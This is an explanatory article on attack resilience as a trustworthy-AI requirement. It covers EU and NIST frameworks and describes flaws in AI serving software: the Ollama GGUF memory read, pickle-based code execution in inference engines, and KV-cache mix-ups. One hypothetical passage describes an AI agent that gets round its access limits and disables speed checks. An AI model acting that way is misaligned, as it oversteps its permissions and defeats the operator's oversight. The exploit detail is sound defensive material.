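# Resilience to attack as a requirement for trustworthy AI: software flaws, hardware flaws and whether they can be ruled out

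## The requirement and the terms it uses

Trustworthy AI is a policy term for artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. Governments, standards bodies and companies define it by listing conditions a system should meet, and most of these lists include resistance to attack. An attack here is a deliberate attempt to make a system do something its owner does not allow, to stop it from working, or to get secrets out of it. The condition covers attacks on parts specific to AI, such as training data, and on the ordinary programs and chips that every AI system needs to run.

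The best-known European list of requirements for trustworthy AI is in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel set up by the Commission, presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and break this down into seven requirements. People must be able to oversee the system and make their own informed decisions; the system must be technically robust and safe; it must respect privacy and use well-managed data; its workings must be traceable and explainable; it must avoid unfair bias and be accessible to everyone; it must benefit society and the environment; and somebody must be accountable for its results. Resilience to attack falls under the second requirement, technical robustness and safety, which has four parts: resilience to attack and security; a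 fall-back plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility.

The group wrote under "Resilience to attack and security" that AI systems, like all software systems, need protection against vulnerabilities that adversaries can exploit. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that an attacker could use to make a system do something its owner does not allow. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. The group listed the data, the model and the underlying infrastructure, both software and hardware, as possible targets. A successful attack may change the data or the system's behaviour, so that the system reaches different decisions or shuts down. Poor security may also lead to physical harm.

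The passage can be read as requiring either that no exploitable flaw remain or that the remaining risk be low enough for the system's use. The guidelines are not binding. Legal duties came later, with the EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act.

### An AI system in layers

A delivery robot might drive along pavements, steer by its cameras and stay connected to its operator's cloud service for orders and updates. The model that recognises pedestrians is one of five layers in this system, though people may think of it as "the AI".

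| Layer | In the delivery robot | What an attacker could change there |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Street images used in training; the pictures now arriving from the cameras | What the model learns, or what it has to judge |
| Trained model | The network that labels parts of a picture as pavement, kerb, person or car, including its weights, i.e. the numbers learned in training | How the robot classifies what is in front of it |
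| Surrounding software | Programs that decode pictures, run the model, plan the route and exchange messages with the cloud; the cloud service itself | The route, the orders, or the model's answer on its way to the motors |
| Operating system and firmware | The system that shares out processor and memory among programs; the low-level code in the camera, radio and motor controller | Any program running above it |
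| Chips | Processor, memory and the circuits of the sensors | The stored values and calculations on which everything else depends |

Each layer depends on those beneath it. Someone who controls the operating system can change the model's answer from "person" to "free pavement" before it reaches the motors, without altering the model. Lower layers don't depend on those above them, but even flawless chips and code will carry out the calculations of a model that mistakes a doctored road sign for something else. An operator who knows that one layer is secure therefore knows rather little about whether the robot is secure.

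*Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) earlier sorted vulnerabilities into three coarser levels: data, algorithms and systems. The data level mostly covers changed conditions rather than attackers, as when a vehicle trained on sunny scenes has to drive at night or in the rain. The paper puts the poisoning of training data under algorithms. One system-level example is an image with such high resolution that an imperfect recognition system hangs. The five layers above divide the system level further because application code, firmware and chips have different flaws, which different companies often have to repair.

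Security agencies take a similarly wide view. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in the NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning*, puts "traditional" cyber attacks alongside newer ones aimed at the learning algorithms and the workflows around them. The guidelines for secure AI development that British and American agencies issued in November 2023, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development*, extend the term "adversarial machine learning" to flaws in hardware, software, workflows and supply chains. (Many researchers keep that term for attacks on the model itself, so it is worth checking which sense a given writer has in mind.)

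"Embedded software" also has two senses. To an engineer it usually means code that lives inside a device, such as the firmware in the robot's motor controller. More loosely, it means any code built into a larger system, such as a picture-decoding library that the developers took from elsewhere and included in their program. That library might run on the robot or in a remote data centre. The requirement covers both senses, because the 2019 text refers to the infrastructure's software without restricting it to either kind, and an attacker can reach the robot through a borrowed library as well as through the firmware.

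### What an attack can damage, and how specialists describe flaws

Security engineers traditionally divide what they protect into three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can obtain information, which in the robot's case means the camera footage, the customers' addresses and the weights of the model. Integrity means that nobody can alter data, code or behaviour without authorisation. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. A forged delivery order violates integrity, and a flood of messages that leaves the robot motionless on a crossing violates availability. One attack may damage all three properties.

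The attack surface is every point at which an attacker can reach the system. The robot's attack surface is large and includes the cameras (anyone can hold something up in front of them), the radio link, the cloud service, the update channel, the maintenance socket behind a panel, and the supplier who sold the training images. Shrinking the surface often takes less work than searching for flaws behind it. For example, the manufacturer can leave out the maintenance socket if the robot doesn't need one in the field.

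Which of those points deserve the most attention depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what access and resources they have, and what they want. A passer-by with stickers, a thief who has taken the robot to a garage, and a competitor who wants the weights call for quite different defences. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text on an EU site, recommends that organisations start from a threat model when choosing measures to anticipate or respond to attacks. A claim that a system is secure has no definite meaning without a threat model. For example, a robot may be secure against anyone on the internet but not against someone with a screwdriver and a week to work on it.

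The remaining terms describe flaws that someone has already found. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the people who could fix it do not yet know about it. Available updates do not protect against a zero-day, so the operator has to rely on the design's other barriers. Once a flaw becomes public, it normally receives a numbered entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, so that the camera maker, the robot maker and the operator can be certain they mean the same flaw. The catalogue holds only known vulnerabilities, so a product may have no entries because it is very well made or because nobody has examined it.

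Many entries also carry a severity score, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System's scale from 0 to 10, where 9 or more counts as critical. Analysts calculate the score from how an attacker reaches the flaw (over a network, or only by handling the device), how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether a user has to do something first, and the likely loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The base score doesn't account for where the software is used, so a flaw in a picture-decoding library gets the same base score in a photo album as in a 40-kilogram vehicle among pedestrians.

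Practice with AI has lagged behind this apparatus. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argues that AI is software and that the ordinary rules apply to it. CISA says AI engineers should give vulnerabilities CVE-style identifiers and list models, and the data they depend on, in software makers' component inventories. It also says programs that load model files should guard against code hidden in those files. This is good advice for the software layers, but it is harder to apply to the trained model. A CVE entry typically describes a fault in particular versions of a product, which the maker then corrects. If the robot's network misreads certain patterns, there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

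### The questions of the 2020 assessment list

The guidelines came with a draft checklist, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI tested with companies and the public in the second half of 2019, partly through fifty in-depth interviews. The group published the result in July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, which organisations use to assess themselves. By then the group had moved fall-back plans from general safety to reliability, but security was still the first of the four parts.

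The first question on attack is whether the system could have damaging effects, for instance on human safety, if it suffers faults, outages, attacks or misuse. The robot plainly could, since it is heavy and moves among people. The next question is whether the system holds a cybersecurity certificate, such as one under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, or complies with particular security standards.

The third question concerns exposure to cyber-attacks. The group asked whether the developer had assessed possible forms of attack and considered different vulnerabilities and entry points, and gave three examples. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Model evasion is crafting an input that looks normal to a person but that the model misclassifies. The document defines the third example, model inversion, in two ways. In the question it means inferring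 the model's parameters, which other writers usually call model extraction or model stealing, while in the glossary it means inferring information about the training data. For the robot's maker, the first attack would give the attacker the company's weights, and the second might reveal something about people in the street images.

All three examples concern the data or the model. None concerns an ordinary programming error, an unprotected update channel or a fault in a chip, even though the group's glossary defines an AI system as software "and possibly also hardware" and the 2019 text had named both as targets. The examples follow the words "such as", so the list excludes nothing, but a developer who checked only these three would have examined the top two of the robot's five layers.

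The last three questions concern the developer's measures: whether it took steps to ensure the system's integrity, robustness and overall security over its lifecycle, whether it red-teamed or pentested the system, and whether it told end-users how long it will supply security updates. In a penetration test, or pentest, authorised testers simulate an attack to find weaknesses. A red team takes the adversary's part more broadly and challenges the organisation as a whole. The update period matters because a robot may stay in service for years after its maker has lost interest in it, and researchers will go on finding flaws in its components throughout that time.

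Under accountability, the High-Level Expert Group also asks whether suppliers, users and other outsiders have a way to report potential vulnerabilities, and whether their reports lead the developer to revise its risk management.

The list does not include the question of whether the system is free of exploitable flaws. Every item is about what the developer did, considered or communicated, or about what would happen if something went wrong. A company could truthfully give the desired answer to each item and still ship a robot with a critical flaw in its radio firmware. The group's members offer no guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. The group's introduction to technical robustness also refers to minimising unintended harm and preventing it "where possible", and the group wanted tested fall-back plans for errors "of whatever origin", which would include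 errors caused by an attacker. This wording suggests that the group expected some attacks to succeed, which supports the graded reading. However, a self-assessment form is weak evidence of what the requirement itself entails, since the group had to write questions that companies could answer.

### "Secure and resilient" in the American framework

The closest American counterpart is the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards. Version 1.0 is still current, though NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which is relevant to the passage about attacks. In April 2026, NIST released a concept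 note for a companion profile on AI in critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system is secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. It is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or can maintain its functions and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". NIST also describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. Security includes that ability, along with ways to avoid attacks, protect against them and respond to them.

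The chapter's examples, like those in the European list, come from the upper layers: inputs designed to fool a model, data poisoning, and the theft of models or training data through the points where users connect to the system. For other security matters, the chapter refers the reader to NIST's general cybersecurity guidance, much as the European group relied on certificates and standards. Elsewhere, NIST does list the security of the underlying software and hardware among the risks of AI systems, and acknowledges that existing guidance cannot deal comprehensively with attacks on machine learning or account for the complex attack surface of AI systems.

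The American text is more explicit than the European one that trustworthiness is a matter of degree. NIST leaves the threshold values for each characteristic to human judgment, expects trade-offs among the characteristics, and describes trustworthiness as a spectrum. It also calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so a robot's accuracy in recognising pedestrians cannot make up for poor security.

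## How resilience differs from security, robustness and reliability

NIST pairs resilience with security, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI puts resilience to attack under robustness. Both also want AI systems to be reliable. The four words name different properties, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another. For the delivery robot they come to roughly this:

| Property | Meaning | A robot that has it |
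|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system works under stated conditions for a stated time | Drives 5,000 hours in ordinary weather without a breakdown |
| Robustness | Performance holds up when inputs or surroundings differ from what the developers expected | Still recognises pedestrians in its first snowfall |
| Security | Attackers cannot violate confidentiality, integrity or availability | Nobody can forge an order, read the camera footage or paralyse the robot with messages |
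| Resilience | Essential functions continue under attack; where they cannot, the system fails safely and recovers | Avoids people and parks itself while an intruder controls the cloud service, then returns to work |

### Where writers disagree

Reliability is the easiest of the three to distinguish from resilience. In *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a NIST handbook for engineers, Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021) use a definition from the engineering association IEEE: something is reliable if it keeps working for a set length of time under conditions specified in advance. They add that these conditions typically leave out deliberate adversaries and cannot include attack methods that nobody has thought of yet. The High-Level Expert Group's glossary in the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* instead defines an AI system as reliable if it behaves as expected even for inputs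 not used in its training or testing, which many engineers would call robustness. This definition has no time period or specified conditions, and read literally it includes inputs that an attacker designed.

In machine-learning research, robustness means that a model keeps performing well when conditions differ from those of its training. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) divides this research into two kinds. Non-adversarial robustness concerns changes that nobody meant as an attack, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images. Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate attacks, such as altering a few pixels. Researchers often measure robustness by how much a model's accuracy drops between ordinary test data and the changed data, with a smaller drop counting as better. By this measure,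 a model that drops from 95% to 85% is less robust than one that drops from 60% to 58%, although the first is right far more often on both sets.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses these terms differently. It gives providers of high-risk systems separate duties of robustness and cybersecurity, which Nolte and colleagues distinguish by intention. On their reading, robustness is resilience against unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies, while cybersecurity is resilience against deliberate attempts to change what the system does. Resilience is then the general term that covers both. What researchers call adversarial robustness would therefore fall under cybersecurity in the Act.

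That distinction is recent. The 2019 guidelines and a European Commission white paper of 2020 still treated resilience to attack as part of robustness, and the Commission first moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the AI Act. The distinction also fits badly with the EU's older Cybersecurity Act, which defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt systems or harm their users, whether or not anyone intended it. *Safety and Robustness*, a chapter in a handbook from the research network TAILOR, describes a similar problem in AI research, where the border between safety (threats without malice) and security (threats with it) has blurred. It argues that protecting the surroundings from a system also requires protecting the system from its surroundings. For example, a robot that a stranger can steer is dangerous to pedestrians even if its maker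 tested the brakes carefully.

Ross and colleagues list three definitions of security. The first is freedom from conditions that can cause a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences. The second is protection against intentional subversion or forced failure. The third is a condition in which protective measures enable an organisation to do its work despite the risks to its systems. Despite the word "freedom", the first definition allows losses with acceptable consequences, and the third assumes that some risk remains.

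Definitions of resilience come from two traditions, one of which is research on dependable computing. Laprie (2008), in *From Dependability to Resilience*, defined resilience as "the persistence of service delivery that can justifiably be trusted, when facing changes", as quoted by the security researcher Marc Dacier. The change might be different weather, new software, a surge of customers or an attack. The phrase in ALTAI, "robustness when facing changes", closely resembles Laprie's definition.

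Ross and colleagues define cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. The robot's operator anticipates by preparing for a lost cloud connection, withstands by letting the robot finish its route offline, recovers by restoring the service, and adapts by changing the design so that the same attack fails next time. The handbook assumes that a skilled attacker will get in and may stay unnoticed for months or years. Engineers who plan for floods and power cuts can usually assume they will know when one has happened, but a recovery plan that starts with an alarm doesn't help against an intruder who goes undetected.

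In *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) merged NIST's definitions of resilience into one, which includes continuing to operate in a degraded state and regaining full operation in a time that suits the system's task. They also mention a much wider sense, in which no AI system is resilient if its use is "fraught with fundamental mistrust". This sense is reasonable when discussing technology in society, but it is too wide for judging resistance to attack, because people may mistrust a system that withstands attacks well.

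### One failing input in 2^32

A small calculation shows how reliability differs from security. Suppose every message to a fleet of delivery robots carries a 32-bit number, which has 2^32 (4,294,967,296) possible values. Because of a programming error, exactly one value makes a robot unlock its parcel compartment without checking who sent the message. The fleet receives a million messages a day, each with a random value.

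On average, the bad value turns up once in 4,295 days, or a little under 12 years. The chance that it turns up in any given year is about 8%, and the chance that the fleet goes 12 years without receiving it is better than one in three. If random messages were the only danger, the operator could reasonably spend the repair money on something else.

The flaw is the same whether or not somebody chooses the inputs, but an attacker who knows the value succeeds at the first try. The same message also works the next day and on every other robot in the fleet.

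More generally, let F be the set of inputs on which the system fails, and D the probability distribution of inputs in normal use. The chance of failure per input is P_D(F), which here is 1/2^32. An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them from D, so security depends on whether F contains an input that the attacker can find and deliver. If it does, the attack succeeds with probability 1, however small P_D(F) is.

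Duplication, a standard remedy for unreliability, fails against an attacker for the same reason. One of the questions in ALTAI is whether the developer planned for fault tolerance, for example through a duplicated system. If two controllers fail independently, each on one input in 2^32, they fail together on only one input in 2^64. But two copies of the same program have the same bad value, so the attacker's message makes both fail. Duplication protects against this attacker only if the two programs have different flaws.

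Random testing doesn't help much either, since a million random test messages have only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including the value. Trying every value takes about 72 minutes at a million per second, so a competent test should find this particular flaw. But if the message carries two 32-bit numbers and only one combination is bad, trying every combination at the same speed takes around 585,000 years. An attacker may not have to search at all, because they might notice the mistake by reading the program.

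### Hard cases

Suppose an attacker floods the robot with forged messages, and it responds by parking at the kerb and switching off its motors. Nobody is hurt and no footage leaks, but the parcel doesn't arrive. Ross and colleagues call a system "securely resilient" if it preserves a secure state despite disruption, including while it moves between normal and degraded modes. The parked robot meets that definition, but they also expect a resilient system to keep carrying out its essential functions. The robot does so if its only essential function is to avoid injuring people, but probably doesn't if it is carrying urgent medicine. A safe shutdown that anyone can trigger also gives attackers an easy way to stop the whole fleet. Stopping can also be unsafe, and on a level crossing it may be the worst thing the robot could do.

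Suppose an intruder takes over the cloud service and sends out false orders for four minutes, until the operator restores it from a clean copy. The service wasn't secure, because the intruder violated its integrity. It may still have been resilient if four minutes is fast enough, which it is for parcels but would not be for a vehicle at speed. Ross and colleagues have a separate term, "resilient otherwise", for systems that keep running through a disruption without staying fully secure, and it fits this case. But recovery only repairs some kinds of damage. If the intruder copied the model's weights, restoring the service doesn't undo the theft. The operator may also be wrong to think that the intruder has gone, and an operator who has recovered but not adapted leaves the original flaw in place, so the intruder can return.

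An authorised user can misuse a system without breaking into it. For example, one of the operator's dispatchers could use a valid password to send a robot past a former partner's house every evening with the cameras on. The AI Act's cybersecurity duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties", which does not seem to describe an employee with a password. The High-Level Expert Group's first question on attack is broader and mentions misuse and malicious use alongside attacks. The announcement of NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021) likewise lists "disgruntled individuals" among the sources of cyber-attacks, next to nation-states and criminal gangs. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to bypass its safety limits, closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, even though the person typing is often authorised to use the model.

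Whether the owner allows the act seems a better test than whether the person has a password. The owner allows dispatchers to plan routes but not to stalk people. If the software gives every dispatcher unrestricted use of the cameras, that is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense. If the owner orders the filming, there is no breach of security, and any objection has to rest on other requirements, such as privacy.

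The hardest case to classify is an AI agent, a program that uses a model to plan and act on its own, attacking the system it runs on. For example, an operator might tell an agent to clear a backlog of deliveries, and the agent might get round its access limits and disable the speed checks. The High-Level Expert Group wanted systems to behave as intended in the presence of "other agents (human or artificial)" that interact with them adversarially. "Other" suggests an outsider, but this agent is part of the operator's own system. The AI Act's division is also awkward here, because the agent is hardly an unauthorised third party and people disagree about whether such a program intends anything. Treating the episode as a robustness problem would mean describing a competent break-in as an error or a fault. The Cybersecurity Act's definition of a threat fits this case better because it does not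 depend on intention.

Engineers mainly need to know whether the agent searches for ways around its limits. If it does, failure rates from normal use don't predict its behaviour, because a program that can read code might find the one value in 2^32 that causes a failure, as a human attacker might. The operator should then include the agent in the threat model as an insider, without having to settle what it wants or whether it wants anything.

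### The argument for the strict reading

On the strict reading, an AI system meets the requirement of resilience to attack only if it has no exploitable vulnerability. The argument for it is short:

1. A system is trustworthy only if people can rely on its behaviour when someone tries to change it.
2. One exploitable flaw lets an attacker change that behaviour.
3. So a trustworthy system has no exploitable flaw.

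The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and neither premise is unreasonable. The first takes what the High-Level Expert Group calls dependability, "the ability to deliver services that can justifiably be trusted", and extends it to hostile conditions. The second is supported by the 2^32 example, in which the rarity of the bad input gave no protection.

One objection to the first premise is that reliance comes in degrees. Laprie himself described justified trust as the avoidance of failures that are "unacceptably frequent or severe", which allows a system that fails occasionally to deserve trust. Another objection is that the premise, like any claim about security, needs a threat model. If "someone" means anybody, with any tools and any amount of time, then no robot is trustworthy, because its computer can always be replaced. If "someone" means the attackers in a particular threat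 model, the argument shows only that a trustworthy system has no flaw that those attackers can exploit. For example, the parcel-compartment flaw is serious if the attacker has read the code, but almost harmless if the attacker has to guess through a channel that carries ten messages a second, because trying every value would take more than 13 years.

Defenders of the strict reading can answer that threat models go out of date. Ross and colleagues note that the methods of the most advanced attackers can become commodity tools for less capable ones, so a petty thief may be able to exploit a flaw that only an intelligence service can exploit today while the robot is still in use. The operator should therefore assume stronger attackers than the ones it expects this year. That seems right, but it supports using a cautious threat model, and the strict reading needs an argument for using no threat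 model at all.

Many flaws never affect the behaviour that matters, which is a problem for the second premise. If the program that displays last month's delivery statistics crashes when it reads a malformed date, the robots keep driving as before. The CVE catalogue's definition of a vulnerability, as Nolte and colleagues quote it, requires only a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a flaw may well qualify for an entry without giving anyone influence over a robot. Calling a flaw exploitable only if it affects the behaviour that matters would make the premise true by definition. But the strict reading would then allow every other flaw, and somebody would have to work out which flaws are exploitable.

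The strict side's best reply is that assessors can't judge flaws one at a time, because attackers chain small flaws together. For example, one flaw might let an outsider run commands inside the statistics program and nowhere else. Another might leave a password in that program's log. The route planner might have an old maintenance function that accepts commands from any program with the password. An assessor could reasonably call each of these minor on its own, but together they let an outsider control where the robots go. The CVE definition allows for such cases with the phrase "one or more weaknesses". The number of combinations also grows fast, since fifty minor flaws make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. The assessor also can't show that a chain is unlikely by multiplying the small probabilities of its steps, because the attacker deliberately picks steps that fit together.

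This reply works against anyone who dismisses a flaw merely because its own effect is small. It doesn't show that every flaw belongs to a chain that reaches something important, and most of those 19,600 sets of three probably don't form such a chain. A chain also fails if any necessary step fails. If the route planner can't receive messages from the statistics program, this chain won't reach the robots, even if the first two flaws remain. The barrier between the two programs might have a flaw of its own, and the strict side could then make its argument about that flaw. But that would be a claim about a few barriers, which is much narrower than a claim about every flaw in the system.

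(There is also a gap between being free of flaws and being known to be free of them. A system could lack exploitable flaws by luck, and its owner would have no good reason to rely on it. This doesn't refute the strict reading, which only states a necessary condition. It does mean that anyone who accepts the strict reading, and also thinks that trust needs justification, has to ask for evidence that the flaws are absent.)

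### The graded reading

The rival view is that a system meets the requirement if the remaining risk from attack is low enough for its use. Risk here combines how likely an attack is to succeed with how much harm it would do. Ross and colleagues take this view when they ask for a degree of resilience "commensurate with the system's criticality". Nolte and colleagues read the AI Act similarly. On their reading, nobody can expect a complex model to resist every attack, and the remaining risk has to be acceptable.

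The word "resilience" favours the graded reading. It refers to the abilities to withstand and recover, which are useful mainly when some attack has got through, so it would be a strange name for a requirement that no attack can get through. This isn't decisive, because the High-Level Expert Group also asks for a preventative approach to risks, and a policy can consistently demand both prevention and recovery.

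The weakness of the graded reading is that it requires the likelihood of an attack to be "low enough", and that likelihood is hard to estimate. It depends on who takes an interest in the system and what they know, and either can change suddenly. The fleet's record is therefore weak evidence, because an attack can come after twelve quiet years if someone reads the code. The company that makes the estimate may also profit from a low one.

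A graded standard can still be strict where it needs to be. A failure of the robot's emergency stop could kill someone, so a low enough risk there might mean no flaw at all that an attacker could exploit by radio. The same operator could accept several known flaws in the statistics program. In that case, both readings set the same requirement for the emergency stop, and the operator has to meet it for one small component rather than for the whole robot.

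## Flaws in the software around the model

Most of the code in an AI system does ordinary work, such as opening files, passing messages between machines and sharing a processor among users. Suppose the company that runs the delivery robots also runs a language model in its cloud service to tell customers where their parcels are. The model is a file of numbers. The software around it includes an inference engine (which runs the model and serves its answers), a monitoring tool, and perhaps a few hundred packages written by people outside the company.

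### A model file that misstates its size

Programs keep data in blocks of memory called buffers, and the memory next to a buffer may hold unrelated data. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the buffer it should be using. An attacker who can cause such a write may be able to take over the program, and one who can cause such a read may learn what is stored there.

Cyera's *Bleeding Llama*, published in May 2026, describes a memory-reading error in Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines. The error, CVE-2026-7482, has a severity score of 9.1. It involves files in GGUF, a format for language models, which give the dimensions and number type of each table of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. When a user asks Ollama to convert an uploaded model to another number type, the server multiplies the dimensions to work out how many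 numbers to read. Older versions didn't check whether the file contained that many. If a file describes a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers at two bytes each but contains only 2,000 bytes of numbers, these versions still read two million bytes, taking the other 1,998,000 from neighbouring memory.

The server then saves everything it has read as part of a new model file. GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) reproduces a demonstration from Cyera's technical report in which that file contained other users' messages, the operator's standing instructions to other models, and the host machine's settings, which often include passwords and keys. The attacker could then get the file off the server because Ollama can send models to other servers and did not restrict where they could go. The missing size check was the serious mistake, but the attacker needed both weaknesses to get the data out.

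Ollama is written in Go, a language that engineers usually call memory-safe. A Go program that tries to read past the end of a buffer normally stops with an error, but Go's "unsafe" package lets programmers use raw memory addresses and skip the bounds checks. Ollama's conversion code used the package to pass an address and a count to a routine that read that many numbers. According to GCVE's copy of the report, Ollama used the package nowhere else. An auditor who started there would have had very little code to read. Using Go therefore narrowed the search, but it didn't show that the code using "unsafe" was sound.

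The fix checks the count against the buffer's real size before the conversion starts. Cyera's researcher reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama's developers proposed a fix on 25 February but left it to him to request a CVE entry. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, had not settled the request by 26 April. He then asked another body that can assign CVE numbers, and the entry appeared on 1 May. For 65 days after the developers proposed the fix, operators could not have found this critical flaw in the catalogue. The researcher had warned the developers in February that users have no reason to hurry to install an update if nobody tells them it fixes a security flaw.

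Cyera estimated that anyone on the internet could reach about 300,000 Ollama servers. The estimate doesn't show how many of them ran an old version or were visited by an attacker.

### Files and messages that run code when loaded

Python programmers often save objects with pickle, a format built into the language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include calling a function. Whoever writes the file chooses the function, so loading a stranger's pickle file amounts to running the stranger's program. This is a problem for AI because PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building models, has a model format based on pickle, and people routinely download models from strangers.

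Safer formats such as SafeTensors and GGUF store a model's numbers and a description of their layout, without instructions that could run code. The program that reads the file can still make a mistake, as the Ollama flaw shows. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked models with at least 1,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of trained models, and found that pickle remained common and that its downloads were rising. People who convert a model often keep the old file, and repositories with both a pickle and a SafeTensors version had 1.70 billion downloads a month. Many of those downloads were probably of the SafeTensors version, so the total overstates how often anyone loads a pickle.

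Programs also use pickle to send messages. A large model may run on several machines that have to exchange data quickly, and many developers use a library called ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version has a convenience function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. This is harmless while only trusted machines can send messages, but if the connection doesn't check who is sending, anyone who can reach it can run code on the receiving machine.

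Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting such attacks, found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and later in several inference engines. It called the pattern ShadowMQ, and The Hacker News (2025) reported all the findings in November 2025.

| Project | Date of the fix | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format for data |
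| vLLM | May 2025 | Replaced the vulnerable engine with a newer one as the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | None complete when Oligo published | Made partial fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None when Oligo published | Left the flaw in place (it is a research project) |

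These repairs differ in strength. A JSON or msgpack message has no built-in way to call a function. NVIDIA's check rejects messages from anyone without the key, which is enough to stop outsiders. But if the messages are still pickles, an intruder who steals the key from one machine can run code on the others.

The flaw spread because developers copied files. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both projects. Copying is more dangerous here than ordinary reuse, because maintainers whose project depends on a library can look it up in the CVE catalogue and install the corrected version, while a copied file has no such connection to its original. CISA's advice to list components in an inventory would have helped only if somebody had thought to list a file that looked like the project's own code. An operator who kept SGLang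 as a backup for vLLM would have had the same flaw in both.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of them clearly on inference servers in use. Plenty of other software uses ZeroMQ, so this isn't a count of vulnerable AI systems. Severity scores are also uncertain. The Hacker News gives two for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, and an operator who repairs only critical flaws would repair it under the higher score but not the lower.

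### Users who share an engine

Processors that can run large models are expensive, and operators don't like to leave them idle, so an inference engine handles many users' requests together in a batch. It also keeps a KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for each stretch of text so that the engine can produce the next word without reprocessing everything before it. If two requests open with the same text, the engine can use one set of results for both. Each user's answer should still depend only on that user's request, which requires the engine to track correctly which results go with which request.

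Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested this bookkeeping in vLLM and SGLang. They used a fuzzer called GRIEF. A fuzzer is a program that generates many varied inputs and checks for failures. GRIEF varies a whole timetable of requests, including when each one arrives and which users cancel or disconnect, whereas most fuzzers vary a single input, such as a file. It shifts the timing, adds and removes events, and splices timetables together. For example, it can combine two timetables so that one fills the cache just before the other puts the engine under pressure.

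Recognising a failure is difficult, since a language model may answer the same question differently for harmless reasons. GRIEF therefore replays suspicious timetables with the randomness switched off. Let y be the original output, y′ the output of the replay, and p the first position where they differ. Let L_p(t) be the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns, during the replay, to the token t (a word or piece of a word) at that position. The tool calculates

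Δ = L_p(y′_p) − L_p(y_p).

If the original token is among the most likely candidates and Δ is below a small threshold, GRIEF discards the case as a near tie. For example, if the replay gives its own token a probability of 0.48 and the original token 0.47, Δ is about 0.02, and a rounding difference could have changed which token was chosen. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.001, Δ is about 6.9, and rounding is not a credible explanation.

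Zhao and colleagues fuzzed each engine for eight hours and found 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which the engines' developers confirmed. By July 2026 the count was 16, with 10 confirmed and four CVE entries, according to Brachfeld (2026), writing for the University of Maryland. Zhao and colleagues' paper classifies only 13 by type. Seven mixed up or corrupted users' data (all confirmed), four made the engine extremely slow for other users (two confirmed), and two crashed or froze it (one confirmed).

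The researchers tested how a mix-up affects an answer, using a confirmed flaw in the KV cache, CVE-2026-7141, and a set of school mathematics problems. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times beside a normal request, and ten times beside a request that triggered the flaw. In one problem, a woman gets 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party, and 15 from her mother. When the problem ran alone, the model correctly answered 87. When it ran beside the triggering request, the model answered 63 in all ten trials. It had worked out the 48 from the party and added the mother's 15 but left out the friend's 24, and its explanation read as smoothly as the correct one.

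Another example is weaker evidence of wrong reasoning. The model reached the right answer, 20, but kept rechecking its work until the output was cut short, and the scoring program took the last number in the output, 40, as the answer. The flaw caused the repeated checking, but the wrong answer came from the scoring. Even so, a program that reads answers automatically would have recorded 40.

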